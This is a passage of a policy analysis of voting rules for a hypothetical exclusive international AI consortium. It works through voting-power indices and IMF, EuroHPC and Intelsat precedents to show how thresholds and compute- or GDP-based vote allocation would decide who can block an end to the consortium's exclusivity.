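If an AI consortium needed 85 percent of the votes to end its exclusivity, a member with 17 percent could block the change alone. That member's consent can also take years even when its executive is in favour, as happened at the IMF. The American administration negotiated the 2010 reform and supported the 16th review, but Congress held up both.

The IMF cases can't show how often this would happen. They are few, they all concern one country in one institution, and they are well known because they stalled. They leave out proposals that members never made because they expected a veto, as well as changes that went through with little trouble.

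They also give no reason to think that a veto holder would judge the dangers of AI badly. The IMF's members mostly lost by waiting, since they had already agreed on what they wanted. A consortium might do better to wait if the majority had underestimated the danger. But most of the likely reasons for American delay, such as budget accounting, rivalry with China and the wish to keep control, had little to do with whether the reform was ready. Similar reasons could keep a consortium's exclusivity in place after the technical case for it had gone.

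Congress acted in 2009 and 2020, when governments urgently needed the IMF to be able to lend. But an AI emergency would probably strengthen the argument for keeping other developers out, so supporters of ending the monopoly could not count on a crisis to hurry a reluctant legislature.

IMF members have also had ways around the veto that members of an AI consortium would lack. When they could not raise quotas, they lent the IMF money instead. China's central bank provides 10.91 percent of these bilateral loans and the United States provides none. The loans earn no votes, however. Governments can also found a rival institution. China sought a larger role in the Asian Development Bank for years, against American resistance, before it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015. For a dissatisfied member of an AI consortium, the equivalent would be founding a rival AI developer, which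 exclusivity forbids. That member could accept the veto, leave if the treaty allowed it, or build in secret.

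## Why a share of votes is not a share of power

IMF members bargain over percentage points of voting weight. But voting weight is a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote changes the result. Depending on the threshold and on how many votes the others hold, a member with 15 percent of the votes can have as much power as one with 25 percent, or none at all.

The worry that a share of votes may not give an equal share of power predates the mathematics for measuring it. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787. Martin feared that large states would have more than their proportionate power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. He was right that votes and power can diverge, but wrong about the House, where they would have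 matched almost exactly. Whether they diverge in a given case has to be calculated.

### Four members and sixteen coalitions

Suppose four governments set up an AI consortium. Member A holds 40 percent of the votes, B 25, C 20 and D 15. A proposal to end exclusivity passes if its supporters' combined share of the votes reaches the threshold.

Each member either supports the proposal or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of supporters. Voting theorists call each set a coalition, even if its members have made no agreement with each other. Eight of the sixteen fall short of 51 percent: nobody (0), D (15), C (20), B (25), C and D (35), A (40), B and D (40), and B and C (45). The table lists the other eight, which are the winning coalitions. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the proposal would fail without that member's votes.

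| Supporters | Votes | Critical at 51 percent | Critical at 67 percent | Critical at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 55 | A, D | (fails) | (fails) |
| A, C | 60 | A, C | (fails) | (fails) |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | (fails) | (fails) |
| A, B | 65 | A, B | (fails) | (fails) |
| A, C, D | 75 | A | A, C, D | (fails) |
| A, B, D | 80 | A | A, B, D | (fails) |
| A, B, C | 85 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C |
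| A, B, C, D | 100 | nobody | A | A, B, C |

Each appearance of a member in the last three columns is a swing. At 51 percent, eight coalitions win. A has six swings, and B, C and D have two each. B gains nothing from holding ten points more than D, because each of them can win with A alone, and without A each needs both of the remaining members.

At a 67 percent threshold, four coalitions win. A has four swings, and the other three still have two each. A can now block alone because the others hold only 60 percent between them.

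At 85 percent only two coalitions win, and A, B and C are critical to both. D has no swings, because the other three reach 85 without it, and if one of them drops out, D's 15 points can't close the gap. This result depends on the wording of the treaty. If a proposal needed *more than* 85 percent, A, B and C would fall just short, and D would go from having no power to having a veto.

Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, gives a real example of a member in D's position. Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community before 1973, and that vote could never change a result.

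### Three ways to measure power

The Banzhaf index turns swings into shares. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, argued in 1965 that a legislator's power is the number of situations in which his vote can determine the outcome. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published much the same idea in 1946, but hardly anyone had noticed. If *s* is a member's number of swings,

Banzhaf index = *s* ÷ the swings of all members added together.

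At 51 percent there are 12 swings, so A has 1/2 of the power and the others have 1/6 each. At 67 percent there are 10, which gives A 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. At 85 percent there are 6, and A, B and C have 1/3 each.

These shares always add up to one, so they can mislead when the threshold changes. An absolute version divides a member's swings by the number of ways in which the other members can vote. With *n* members,

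absolute Banzhaf power = *s* ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹.

A member's absolute power is the probability that its vote decides the result if every other member tosses a fair coin. B's absolute power is 2/8, or 1/4, at all three thresholds. Its share of power grows from 1/6 to 1/5 to 1/3 because A, and finally D, lose power. Felsenthal and Machover say that researchers commonly mistook a larger share for more power.

The other standard measure comes from Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, and it counts orders instead of coalitions. Members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the member whose votes first reach the threshold is pivotal. As Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, gives the formula,

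Shapley–Shubik index = orders in which the member is pivotal ÷ *n*!,

where *n*! is the number of possible orders, 24 for four members. At 51 and 85 percent the results equal the Banzhaf shares. At 67 percent A is pivotal whenever it comes third or last, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders. It therefore has 1/2 of the power on this index and 2/5 on Banzhaf's.

The two indices rest on different ideas of power. Shapley and Shubik adapted a formula from game theory for what a player can expect to win from a fixed prize, while Banzhaf and Penrose measured how often a vote affects the outcome. The American sociologist James Coleman objected that most votes in a public body settle whether the body will act, rather than how to divide a prize, and that the consequences fall on every member, however it voted. A vote on exclusivity largely fits Coleman's description, though it would be more like a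 contest for a prize if members could sell their consent, say for a larger share of the consortium's profits.

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated three things that the Banzhaf index runs together. If *W* is the number of winning coalitions,

power of the body to act = *W* ÷ 2ⁿ

power of a member to prevent action = *s* ÷ *W*

power of a member to initiate action = *s* ÷ (2ⁿ − *W*).

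A member's power to prevent is the chance that it could block a proposal that would otherwise pass, and its power to initiate is the chance that it could pass one that would otherwise fail. The figures for the four-member consortium are as follows, with C's the same as B's.

| Threshold | Power to act | A prevents | A initiates | B prevents | B initiates | D prevents | D initiates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
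| 51 percent | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 67 percent | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 85 percent | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

Member A can already block any proposal at a 67 percent threshold, so raising the threshold to 85 percent adds nothing to its power to prevent action. The higher threshold does make A's own proposals harder to pass. At 67 percent, A needs any two of the other three members, but at 85 percent it needs both B and C, each of which then has a veto too. Coleman found an extreme case in the United Nations Security Council. Its original rules left it almost unable to act, and its enlargement reduced its power to act still further.

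### Leech's figures for the IMF

The IMF had 178 members in 1999, which makes 2¹⁷⁸ coalitions, a number with 54 digits, so nobody could list them by hand. Leech, an economist, applied his own algorithm for large voting bodies to that year's voting weights, when the United States held 17.55 percent of the votes in the Board of Governors. He then varied the threshold from 50 to 100 percent. All figures in the table are percentages.

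| Threshold | IMF's power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | US share of Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 25.4 |
| 55 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 17.6 |
| 60 | 21.9 | 98.3 | 27.6 | 15.9 |
| 65 | 10.1 | 99.8 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 70 | 3.2 | 99.99 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 0.58 | 100 | 0.58 | 6.2 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 85 | 0.0012 | 100 | 0.0012 | 3.6 |
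| 90 | under 0.00001 | 100 | under 0.00001 | 3.4 |
| 95 | under 0.00001 | 100 | under 0.00001 | 3.1 |
| 100 | under 0.00001 | 100 | under 0.00001 | 0.6 |

On ordinary decisions, the United States had about a quarter of the power with little more than a sixth of the votes. When a decision needed 85 percent of the votes, the United States had 3.573 percent of the power and Japan had 3.565 percent, although the United States had almost three times as many votes. On the Executive Board, which had 24 directors, the United States' power also fell, from 22.3 percent under a simple majority to 6.5 percent under an 85 percent majority.

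Since the IMF began, the United States has had a larger share of the power over ordinary decisions than of the votes. In a preliminary study, *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (1998) calculated power for every year since 1946. The United States began with 33 percent of the votes and more than 43 percent of the power, and by 1996 it had 18 percent of the votes and more than 21 percent of the power. Leech also calculated that if the fifteen countries then in the European Union had voted as one in 1996, their 28 percent of the votes would have given them almost 40 percent of the power, reducing American power.

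That earlier study used both indices. They agreed well enough on ordinary decisions but differed so much on decisions requiring special majorities that Leech could draw few general conclusions. In 2002 he used only the Banzhaf and Coleman indices, partly because of Coleman's objection and partly because the Shapley–Shubik index had fitted the evidence badly in his own research on shareholder voting.

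Leech concludes that the American insistence on 85 percent is counterproductive. It secures a veto, but it leaves the United States with almost no power to get anything adopted, and it cripples the IMF as a body that decides by voting. He recommends simple majorities for everything, along with new voting weights that would make each member's power match its present share of the votes. His procedure finds these weights by repeated correction:

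new weight = old weight + *λ* × (intended power − present power),

where *λ* is a positive number that sets the size of each correction. For the United States to have 17.55 percent of the power, it would need 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority and 69.78 percent under the 85 percent rule. No consortium could tie power to contributions at such a threshold and keep voting weights that looked anything like the contributions.

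### Keynes's objection

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that produced the IMF, had made this argument in 1943 without the arithmetic. The American plan required four fifths of the votes for a few major decisions so that the United States could block them. Keynes wanted simple majorities. In his first speech in the House of Lords, he warned that the American rule could give any small group a veto. Gold-producing countries, for example, might stop the United States from changing the gold value of the dollar even while far too much gold was flowing in. He therefore thought the American plan might require countries to give up more sovereignty than the British one.

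Two months later he wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the 80 percent rule would limit America's power to make changes it wanted "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes".

Keynes was right about small groups. In the four-member consortium, B and C gain vetoes over A when the threshold reaches 85 percent, and developing countries blocked an IMF proposal in 1994. But his letter is more careful than Leech's conclusion because he weighs a loss against a gain. Which matters more depends on whether a government wants change.

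### What the coin tosses leave out

Banzhaf's and Coleman's measures count every coalition once. This amounts to assuming that each member votes by tossing a fair coin, independently of the others and regardless of what it wants.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, disputed this assumption in studies of the European Union. They imagined seven governments with one vote each, of which five must agree. A power index gives each government 1/7. They then numbered the governments from 1 to 7 by how much European integration each wanted. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 could never form a coalition by themselves, because any change that suited both 4 and 6 would also suit 5. Of the 21 possible groups of five, only three have no such gap: 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. These groups have 15 places in total. Governments 3, 4 and 5 each hold three of them and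 governments 1 and 7 hold one each, so Garrett and Tsebelis put the power of each central government at 3/15 and that of each extreme one at 1/15.

Defenders of the indices reply that this criticism misunderstands what the indices are for. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) argue in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that a constitution should outlast the governments that sign it, so its designers ought to ignore current preferences. They accept that anyone who wants to measure actual power must include those preferences. Leech likewise calls the indices a tool for designing institutions. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that treating all possible states of the world as equally likely is a substantive assumption too.

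The defence is a good one for the European Union, whose governments vote on many issues, from fishing to car exhausts, and whose alliances shift. It is much weaker for a clause on ending exclusivity, because that clause covers one question and the founders can guess in advance that a member with a large investment will be slow to say yes.

A's power under the Shapley–Shubik index depends heavily on the order in which governments come to support a proposal. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) describes the index's orders as "orders of support". In a vote on exclusivity, an order could be the sequence in which governments become convinced that opening is safe. The index assumes that all 24 sequences are equally likely. Suppose instead that A profits most from exclusivity and is always convinced last. At a 51 percent threshold, the other three governments,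 with 60 percent of the votes, can end exclusivity before A is convinced, so A is never pivotal and its power falls from 1/2 to zero. At 67 and 85 percent, the others need A's votes, so A is pivotal in every sequence and its power is 1. Raising the threshold from 51 to 85 percent therefore increases A's power if A is always last, but reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3 if all sequences are equally likely.

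The IMF's record also fits badly with the assumption that members vote at random. If they did, a proposal would win 85 percent of the votes about once in 80,000 attempts, yet the governors adopted quota increases by that majority in 2010 and 2023. Governments consult before they vote and don't usually put forward a proposal that half the membership opposes.

For the same reason, the indices blur the difference between a near-veto and a real one. Leech's table gives the United States a power to prevent of 100 percent at a threshold of 80 as well as at 85. But in 1999 the other members held 82.45 percent of the votes, so at 80 percent they could have overruled the United States if nearly all of them had agreed. Votes cast by coin toss would almost never produce such agreement, but negotiation can, and it came close over the 1997 amendment. When American negotiators gave up votes in the 1970s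 to have the threshold raised from 80 to 85, they gained protection that the index values at practically nothing. It is more likely that the index understates the value of that protection than that the negotiators overestimated it.

Garrett and Tsebelis argue that the power to make proposals that are hard to amend matters at least as much as the final vote. If the consortium's members could vote on opening only when management proposed it, a funder with influence over management might be able to prevent opening without holding a blocking share. A funder that wanted exclusivity to end could also benefit from this rule, by having management offer the other members a choice between that funder's preferred terms and no opening.

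### Wanting exclusivity kept, and wanting it ended

A threshold's effect on a particular funder can be measured by holding that funder's preference fixed while the other three members still vote by coin toss. The table shows how often A and D get the outcome they want, assuming that exclusivity continues unless a proposal to end it passes.

| Threshold | A wants it kept | A wants it ended | D wants it kept | D wants it ended |
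|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 7/8 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 67 percent | 1 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 3/8 |
| 85 percent | 1 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

With a 51 percent threshold, A gets the result it votes for unless all three other voters oppose it, which happens one time in eight. With an 85 percent threshold, A can always block a proposal by voting no, but it needs both B and C to vote yes to pass one.

A's absolute Banzhaf power is how much its vote changes a proposal's chance of passing. At the 85 percent threshold, a proposal passes one time in four with A's support and never without it, so A's power is 1/4. That is down from 3/4, even though A can now block any proposal to end exclusivity.

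Leech's figures for the United States divide in the same way. If every other member voted by coin toss, the United States would get its way 88 percent of the time under a simple majority, whether it wanted a proposal to pass or to fail. Under the 85 percent rule, it would always succeed in blocking a proposal but would succeed in passing one only about once in 40,000 votes. Leech's conclusion that the 85 percent rule limits American power is therefore correct for a government that wants change, but a government content with the status quo loses nothing under the rule.

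If D wants exclusivity kept, it does better under the 85 percent threshold, where it has no power, than under the 51 percent threshold, where it has a sixth of the power. At 85 percent, a no vote from A, B or C is enough to keep exclusivity, so D gets the outcome it wants seven times in eight. At 51 percent, it gets that outcome only five times in eight.

The political philosopher Brian Barry, who wrote the 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?", defined luck as the chance that an actor gets its way without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying would raise that chance. He held that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome (definitions quoted in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005). By these definitions, D is lucky. Barry had dismissed the Banzhaf index as a gimmick, but Felsenthal and Machover show that decisiveness as he defined it is exactly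 half of absolute Banzhaf power when all votes are coin tosses.

Lukes and Haglund doubt that consistent good fortune should be called luck. They argue that when outcomes regularly suit the same people, political choices and unequal power usually keep it that way. D may get the outcomes it wants because of how other members vote, but if A got the 85 percent threshold written into the treaty, it secured its favorable outcomes itself.

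The odds also depend on how the other members lean, and a veto helps a member most when it expects all the others to oppose it. Suppose the danger has visibly receded, and B, C and D each favour opening with a probability of 90 percent, still independently. At a 51 percent threshold, an A that wants to keep exclusivity succeeds only 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³), while an A that wants to end it succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. At 85 percent, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds 81 percent of the time (0.9²). Raising the threshold therefore increases the first A's chance of success by 73 points and lowers the second's by 19. With fair coins, it increased the first's by only 12.5 points and lowered the second's by 62.5.

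A founder may not know whether it will later want to keep exclusivity or end it. Suppose that A would find it equally bad to lose exclusivity when it wants to keep it and to be stuck with it when it wants to end it. If each partner is independently as likely to vote for opening as against, A should prefer an 85 percent threshold to a simple majority only if it is more than five sixths sure that it will want to keep exclusivity. If each partner instead has a 90 percent chance of voting for opening, A needs to be only more than 21 percent sure.

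In either case, A has no reason, on present votes, to prefer 85 percent to 67. Both thresholds give it a veto, and the higher one only makes its own proposals harder to pass. A funder that wants to block alone should ask for the lowest threshold that lets it do so, with some margin in case its share of the votes shrinks. The IMF's 85 percent threshold fit that advice fairly well in 1999, when any threshold above 82.45 percent would have given the United States a veto. Leech compares the 85 percent rule with a simple majority, under which the United States would have had no veto.

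## Counting contributions in money, usage or compute

Founders who have agreed on a voting threshold still need to decide how to allocate votes, and that choice can matter more than the threshold. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States could pass or block any proposal alone if votes were allocated by each country's share of the world's AI compute, but could do neither if they were allocated by the size of each economy.

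### What could earn votes

| What earns votes | Who gains weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | governments with large budgets | paying in |
| Equity | early investors | investing early and protecting the return |
| Compute supplied | countries with many data centres, above all the United States | building data centres |
| Use of the system | large economies that adopt AI quickly | buying AI services, needed or not |
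| Chips and equipment | the few places that make them, such as Taiwan | supplying the consortium, and perhaps withholding supplies from other members |
| Staff | countries with many AI researchers | sending people, and claiming those who emigrated |

Cash is the easiest contribution to count. A draft treaty for an AGI consortium uses equity, which also gives its holders a claim on profits and so a reason to keep the monopoly. Heavy users who own little of the consortium have a reason to end the monopoly, because they pay its prices. The satellite consortium Intelsat removed this difference in interests by setting ownership shares according to use.

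Giving votes for chips would create a diplomatic problem over Taiwan. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Taiwan belongs to neither the IMF nor the World Bank, and China would probably oppose giving it a seat. The founders would also have to put a value on everything else that goes into AI hardware. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements.

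Staff are hard to assign to a country. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian working in California, but under a voting rule both Canada and the United States could claim her as a contribution.

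### The IMF's quota formula

The IMF combines several measures in a formula that its members agreed in 2008. Each variable is a country's share of the world total:

formula share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. GDP is a blend, 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from other countries. Variability is how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan. The exponent slightly favours small members, so a country that scores 200 times as much as another inside the brackets gets a formula share only about 153 times as large.

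The formula guides bargaining over quotas but does not determine the outcome. Ranck and Smith say that members' quotas depend primarily on their relative size in the world economy. That is a fair description of the principle, but China's share was about half of what the formula implied. The equal increase of 2023 did not use the formula.

Members are now arguing over a new formula. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported in October that the IMF was exploring one that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so any formula that raises some countries' shares must lower others'. Every government can work out the effect on its own share before it agrees, and this matters especially to the United States, whose veto is at stake.

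An AI consortium could combine cash, compute and usage in a formula, but its members would bargain in the same way over how much each one counts. The formula would settle the matter only if the treaty made its results binding.

### Who could block if votes followed compute

The latest national estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. In a finding dated 27 October 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taipei journalist 何 (2026) explains that these records work for this purpose because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. 何 adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half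 of 2026.

If every country joined the consortium and received votes in proportion to its compute, the United States would have 72 percent of the votes and China 10. The European Union would have about 5 percent, if the 2025 estimate that Abecassis and colleagues give still holds. If votes instead followed GDP at market exchange rates, the United States would have 26 percent, the European Union 18 and China 17, based on rough figures for 2025.

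| Threshold | Who blocks alone, votes by compute | Who blocks alone, votes by GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One half | United States (can also pass alone) | nobody |
| Two thirds | United States (can also pass alone) | nobody |
| 85 percent | United States | United States, China, and the European Union if it votes as one |

With votes by compute, the United States could end exclusivity alone at either of the two lower thresholds. An 85 percent threshold would prevent this, because the United States would need another 13 points, more than China could supply. The other members would hold only 28 percent between them, so they could not end exclusivity without the United States at any of the three thresholds.

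If votes were allocated by GDP and the threshold were two-thirds, members other than the United States would hold 74 percent of the votes and could end exclusivity over American opposition. Any two of the three largest members could still block it together. But with an 85 percent threshold, more members would have a veto under GDP-based voting than under compute-based voting. To keep any single member from preserving the monopoly, the founders would therefore need to change both the basis for allocating votes and the threshold.

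The method of measuring GDP also affects who holds a veto. At purchasing power parity, the United States has just under 15 percent of world output, China about 20 percent and the European Union about 14 percent, so at an 85 percent threshold only China could block a decision alone.

A smaller consortium would give the United States even more weight. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had compute equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. In a G7 consortium with votes by compute, the United States would have 93 percent of the vote and could pass any proposal alone, even at the 85 percent threshold. With votes by GDP, it would have nearly 60 percent, so it could block proposals at all three thresholds but could pass them alone only at one half.

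These calculations assume that each country would contribute the same fraction of its national compute, which no treaty could take for granted.

### Why compute is hard to count

China's share depends on the unit. 何 gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives about 11 percent when the unit is electrical power. At an 85 percent threshold, China would have a veto if the treaty counted chips but not if it counted performance or power. Epoch AI gave China 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, which would be just short of a veto. The *Compute Forecast* assumes China will be at around 15 percent again in 2031.

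None of these estimates is precise enough to decide a veto. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little. Coverage is incomplete elsewhere too. The October 2025 figures for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 total about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The cluster data therefore omit most of the world's AI chips, though they may still give roughly the right proportions.

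Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. If declared chips earned votes, China would have to choose between giving up votes and revealing chips that the United States had tried to keep from it. The other members would have to decide whether to reward smuggling with votes.

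Even an accurate record of chip deliveries would not show how much compute a member could supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips may take further time to install and bring online. A consortium that gave votes on delivery would count chips that were not yet running, so it would do better to count only machines that its own staff could use and test.

Compute also loses its relative value very quickly. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose that a founder supplies 20 percent of a consortium's compute and adds nothing, while the other members expand at that rate. A year later its share is

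20 ÷ (20 + 80 × 3.3) = 7 percent,

and after two years it is about 2 percent. It would lose its veto under an 85 percent threshold after three and a half months. Growth may be slowing. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the founder would still be down to 9 percent after one year.

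The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years. Compute growing 3.3-fold a year would increase almost 400-fold in that time, so a consortium that based votes on compute would have to recalculate them several times a year or accept that they no longer matched contributions. With frequent recalculation, members would have to keep buying chips to protect their votes, which would work against the unhurried development that a monopoly is meant to allow. A ban on outside training might slow the growth of compute, but members competing for votes would still have a reason to add more.

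### Companies' chips and other countries' data centres

Companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The American government would have to buy, rent or requisition these chips to contribute them. It might instead persuade the companies to supply the consortium directly, but then the treaty would have to specify whether the government or the companies held the votes.

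Epoch AI reports that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, and that much of the world's compute goes to work outside the leading laboratories. National compute totals therefore include much hardware that runs other services and whose owners might not want to give it up.

Location is an equally poor guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many are available remotely through the cloud. If an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia can regulate its power supply, the United States can regulate the company, and customers in a third country may do most of the computing. Liu and Turobov find similar mismatches across the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in it, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. For Vietnam, the figures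 are one and four. They add that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its operations proves that a government has control.

If the treaty counted compute by its owner's headquarters, the United States would get votes for data centres it could not physically protect or inspect. If it counted compute by location, countries could gain votes by attracting foreign investment, and the owners could later put new machines elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues advise a partnership of middle powers to minimise its use of compute that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. A voting rule could apply the same caution by giving votes only for capacity that a member had legally committed to the consortium for a fixed period, regardless of who owned it before. That would measure actual contributions rather than national wealth, but someone would still have to value them.

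### How EuroHPC ties votes to contributions

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and participating states, has had to solve some of these problems. Its 2021 statutes, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, give the Union half of all votes and require it to cast them as a block. The states split the other half differently depending on the decision.

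| Decision | How the states share their half | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| General administration, such as the budget and new members | equally | the Union, plus at least half of the states' votes |
| Planning purchases and choosing host sites | by number and population, EU members only | the Union, plus 55 percent of EU members with 65 percent of their population |
| Launching tenders, approving bids, and transferring, selling or scrapping a machine | by contribution to that machine | 75 percent of all votes |
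| Research, skills and networking programmes | equally, then by number and population | the Union, plus 55 percent of the states' votes, then the same majority as for planning purchases |

(A machine bought jointly with private partners is an exception. The states decide on its sale by number and population.)

EuroHPC therefore ties votes to contributions only for certain decisions about a machine, and it counts contributions to each machine separately. A large contribution to one computer gives a state no extra votes on another computer or on the budget. The Union can block any of these contribution-weighted decisions alone. A state can do so only if it holds more than 25 percent of all votes, which requires it to have supplied more than half of the states' combined contributions to that machine. Absent members' votes count towards the total, as they do for special majorities at the IMF.

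Contributions can be in cash or in kind, but in-kind contributions to a machine earn votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them beforehand. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* sets out the valuation method, which uses the contributor's costs under normal accounting standards. An outside auditor certifies those costs, and EuroHPC can check the method. Counting costs in euros avoids having to choose chips, performance or electrical power as the unit of measurement. However, it does not adjust for technical progress, so a euro spent on an old machine counts as much as a euro spent on a much better new one.

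Contributing money or computing time does not always bring voting power. Industry associations that belong to EuroHPC must bring in at least €900 million, yet their chairs attend the board only as observers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which extended EuroHPC's work to very large AI data centres called gigafactories, encourages member states to offer EuroHPC spare computing time on their AI facilities. According to its preamble, this time should not count as a financial or in-kind contribution, so a state gains no voting weight by offering it.

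The 2026 regulation also has a test for foreign ownership. The company that represents a gigafactory must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled, directly or indirectly, by people or companies established there. An AI consortium could use a similar test before crediting a member with a data centre, though it would exclude many sites that American companies own abroad.

EuroHPC has no monopoly to end, so its rules are only a partial precedent. If an AI consortium copied them, large funders would have extra votes on selling a data centre but not on general policy. The founders would then have to settle whether releasing a model's weights counts as disposing of an asset, which the funders would decide, or as changing who may have frontier AI, which the members would decide under another rule.

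### How the largest contributor can stay the largest

Exclusivity can increase the voting weight of the member that already has the most. Suppose member A has paid in 40 of a consortium's 100 units of capital and holds 40 percent of the votes. The monopoly earns 100 units and distributes them in proportion to capital. If every member reinvests the same fraction, the voting weights don't change. But if A reinvests everything and the others, who need the money elsewhere, reinvest half, A's capital rises to 80 and theirs to 90. A now has 47 percent of the votes. If profits again equal capital and the members do the same, A reaches 54 percent and can pass any proposal that needs a simple majority by itself.

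A could also gain more than its share of the profits indirectly, for example if its companies built the data centres or sold services based on the consortium's models. Epoch AI reports that in today's competitive market, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. A monopoly would direct such revenue to one organisation and its suppliers.

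Control over supplies can have a similar effect. 何 notes that American export controls directly affect how the world's AI capacity is distributed. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If members received votes in proportion to their compute, the United States could reduce China's voting weight by refusing to sell it hardware. A consortium using this system would therefore need a rule guaranteeing supplies to members in good standing.

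The largest contributor may also be able to stop others from changing the weights. An AI consortium that copied the IMF's rules on changing quotas would preserve its founders' weights even after other members began paying far more. If votes were allocated by compute, the United States would hold 72 percent and could decide alone whether to keep the formula, even without a special-majority rule.

Automatic recalculation would remove the need for consent, but it would suit some founders much better than others. A member whose compute was growing faster than everyone else's would gain votes every quarter. One that had paid generously at the start and then stopped would want the original weights fixed in the treaty. Cumulative cash contributions would change more slowly than compute, but counting them would leave early funders with votes long after the machines they had paid for were obsolete.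 A treaty could reduce the weight of each payment over time and cap any one member's share, if members agreed to both rules before they knew who would lose from them.

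## How Intelsat's exclusivity ended

Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a single global system of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for an exclusive AI consortium. Its members shared the costs, voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system, and at first agreed not to build rivals. Its exclusivity ended in stages, some of which the members voted on. The decisive step came in 1984, when the United States decided to license competitors, which it could do without any other member's vote.

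### The voting rules of 1964

Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints Intelsat's founding treaty. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, its share of the satellites and its votes on the governing committee. The United States had 61 percent and Britain, the next largest, had 8.4 percent.

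Negotiators estimated each country's future use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). This raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. For example, a country with 50 of the world's 100 units of international traffic would have a 50 percent share. Counting 20 units of its domestic traffic as well would give it 70 of 120 units, or about 58 percent.

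New members' quotas came out of everyone else's in proportion, but together the newcomers could hold no more than 17 percent. The American share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent. (Forethought starts from 60.1 percent and gives the minimum as 50.5.)

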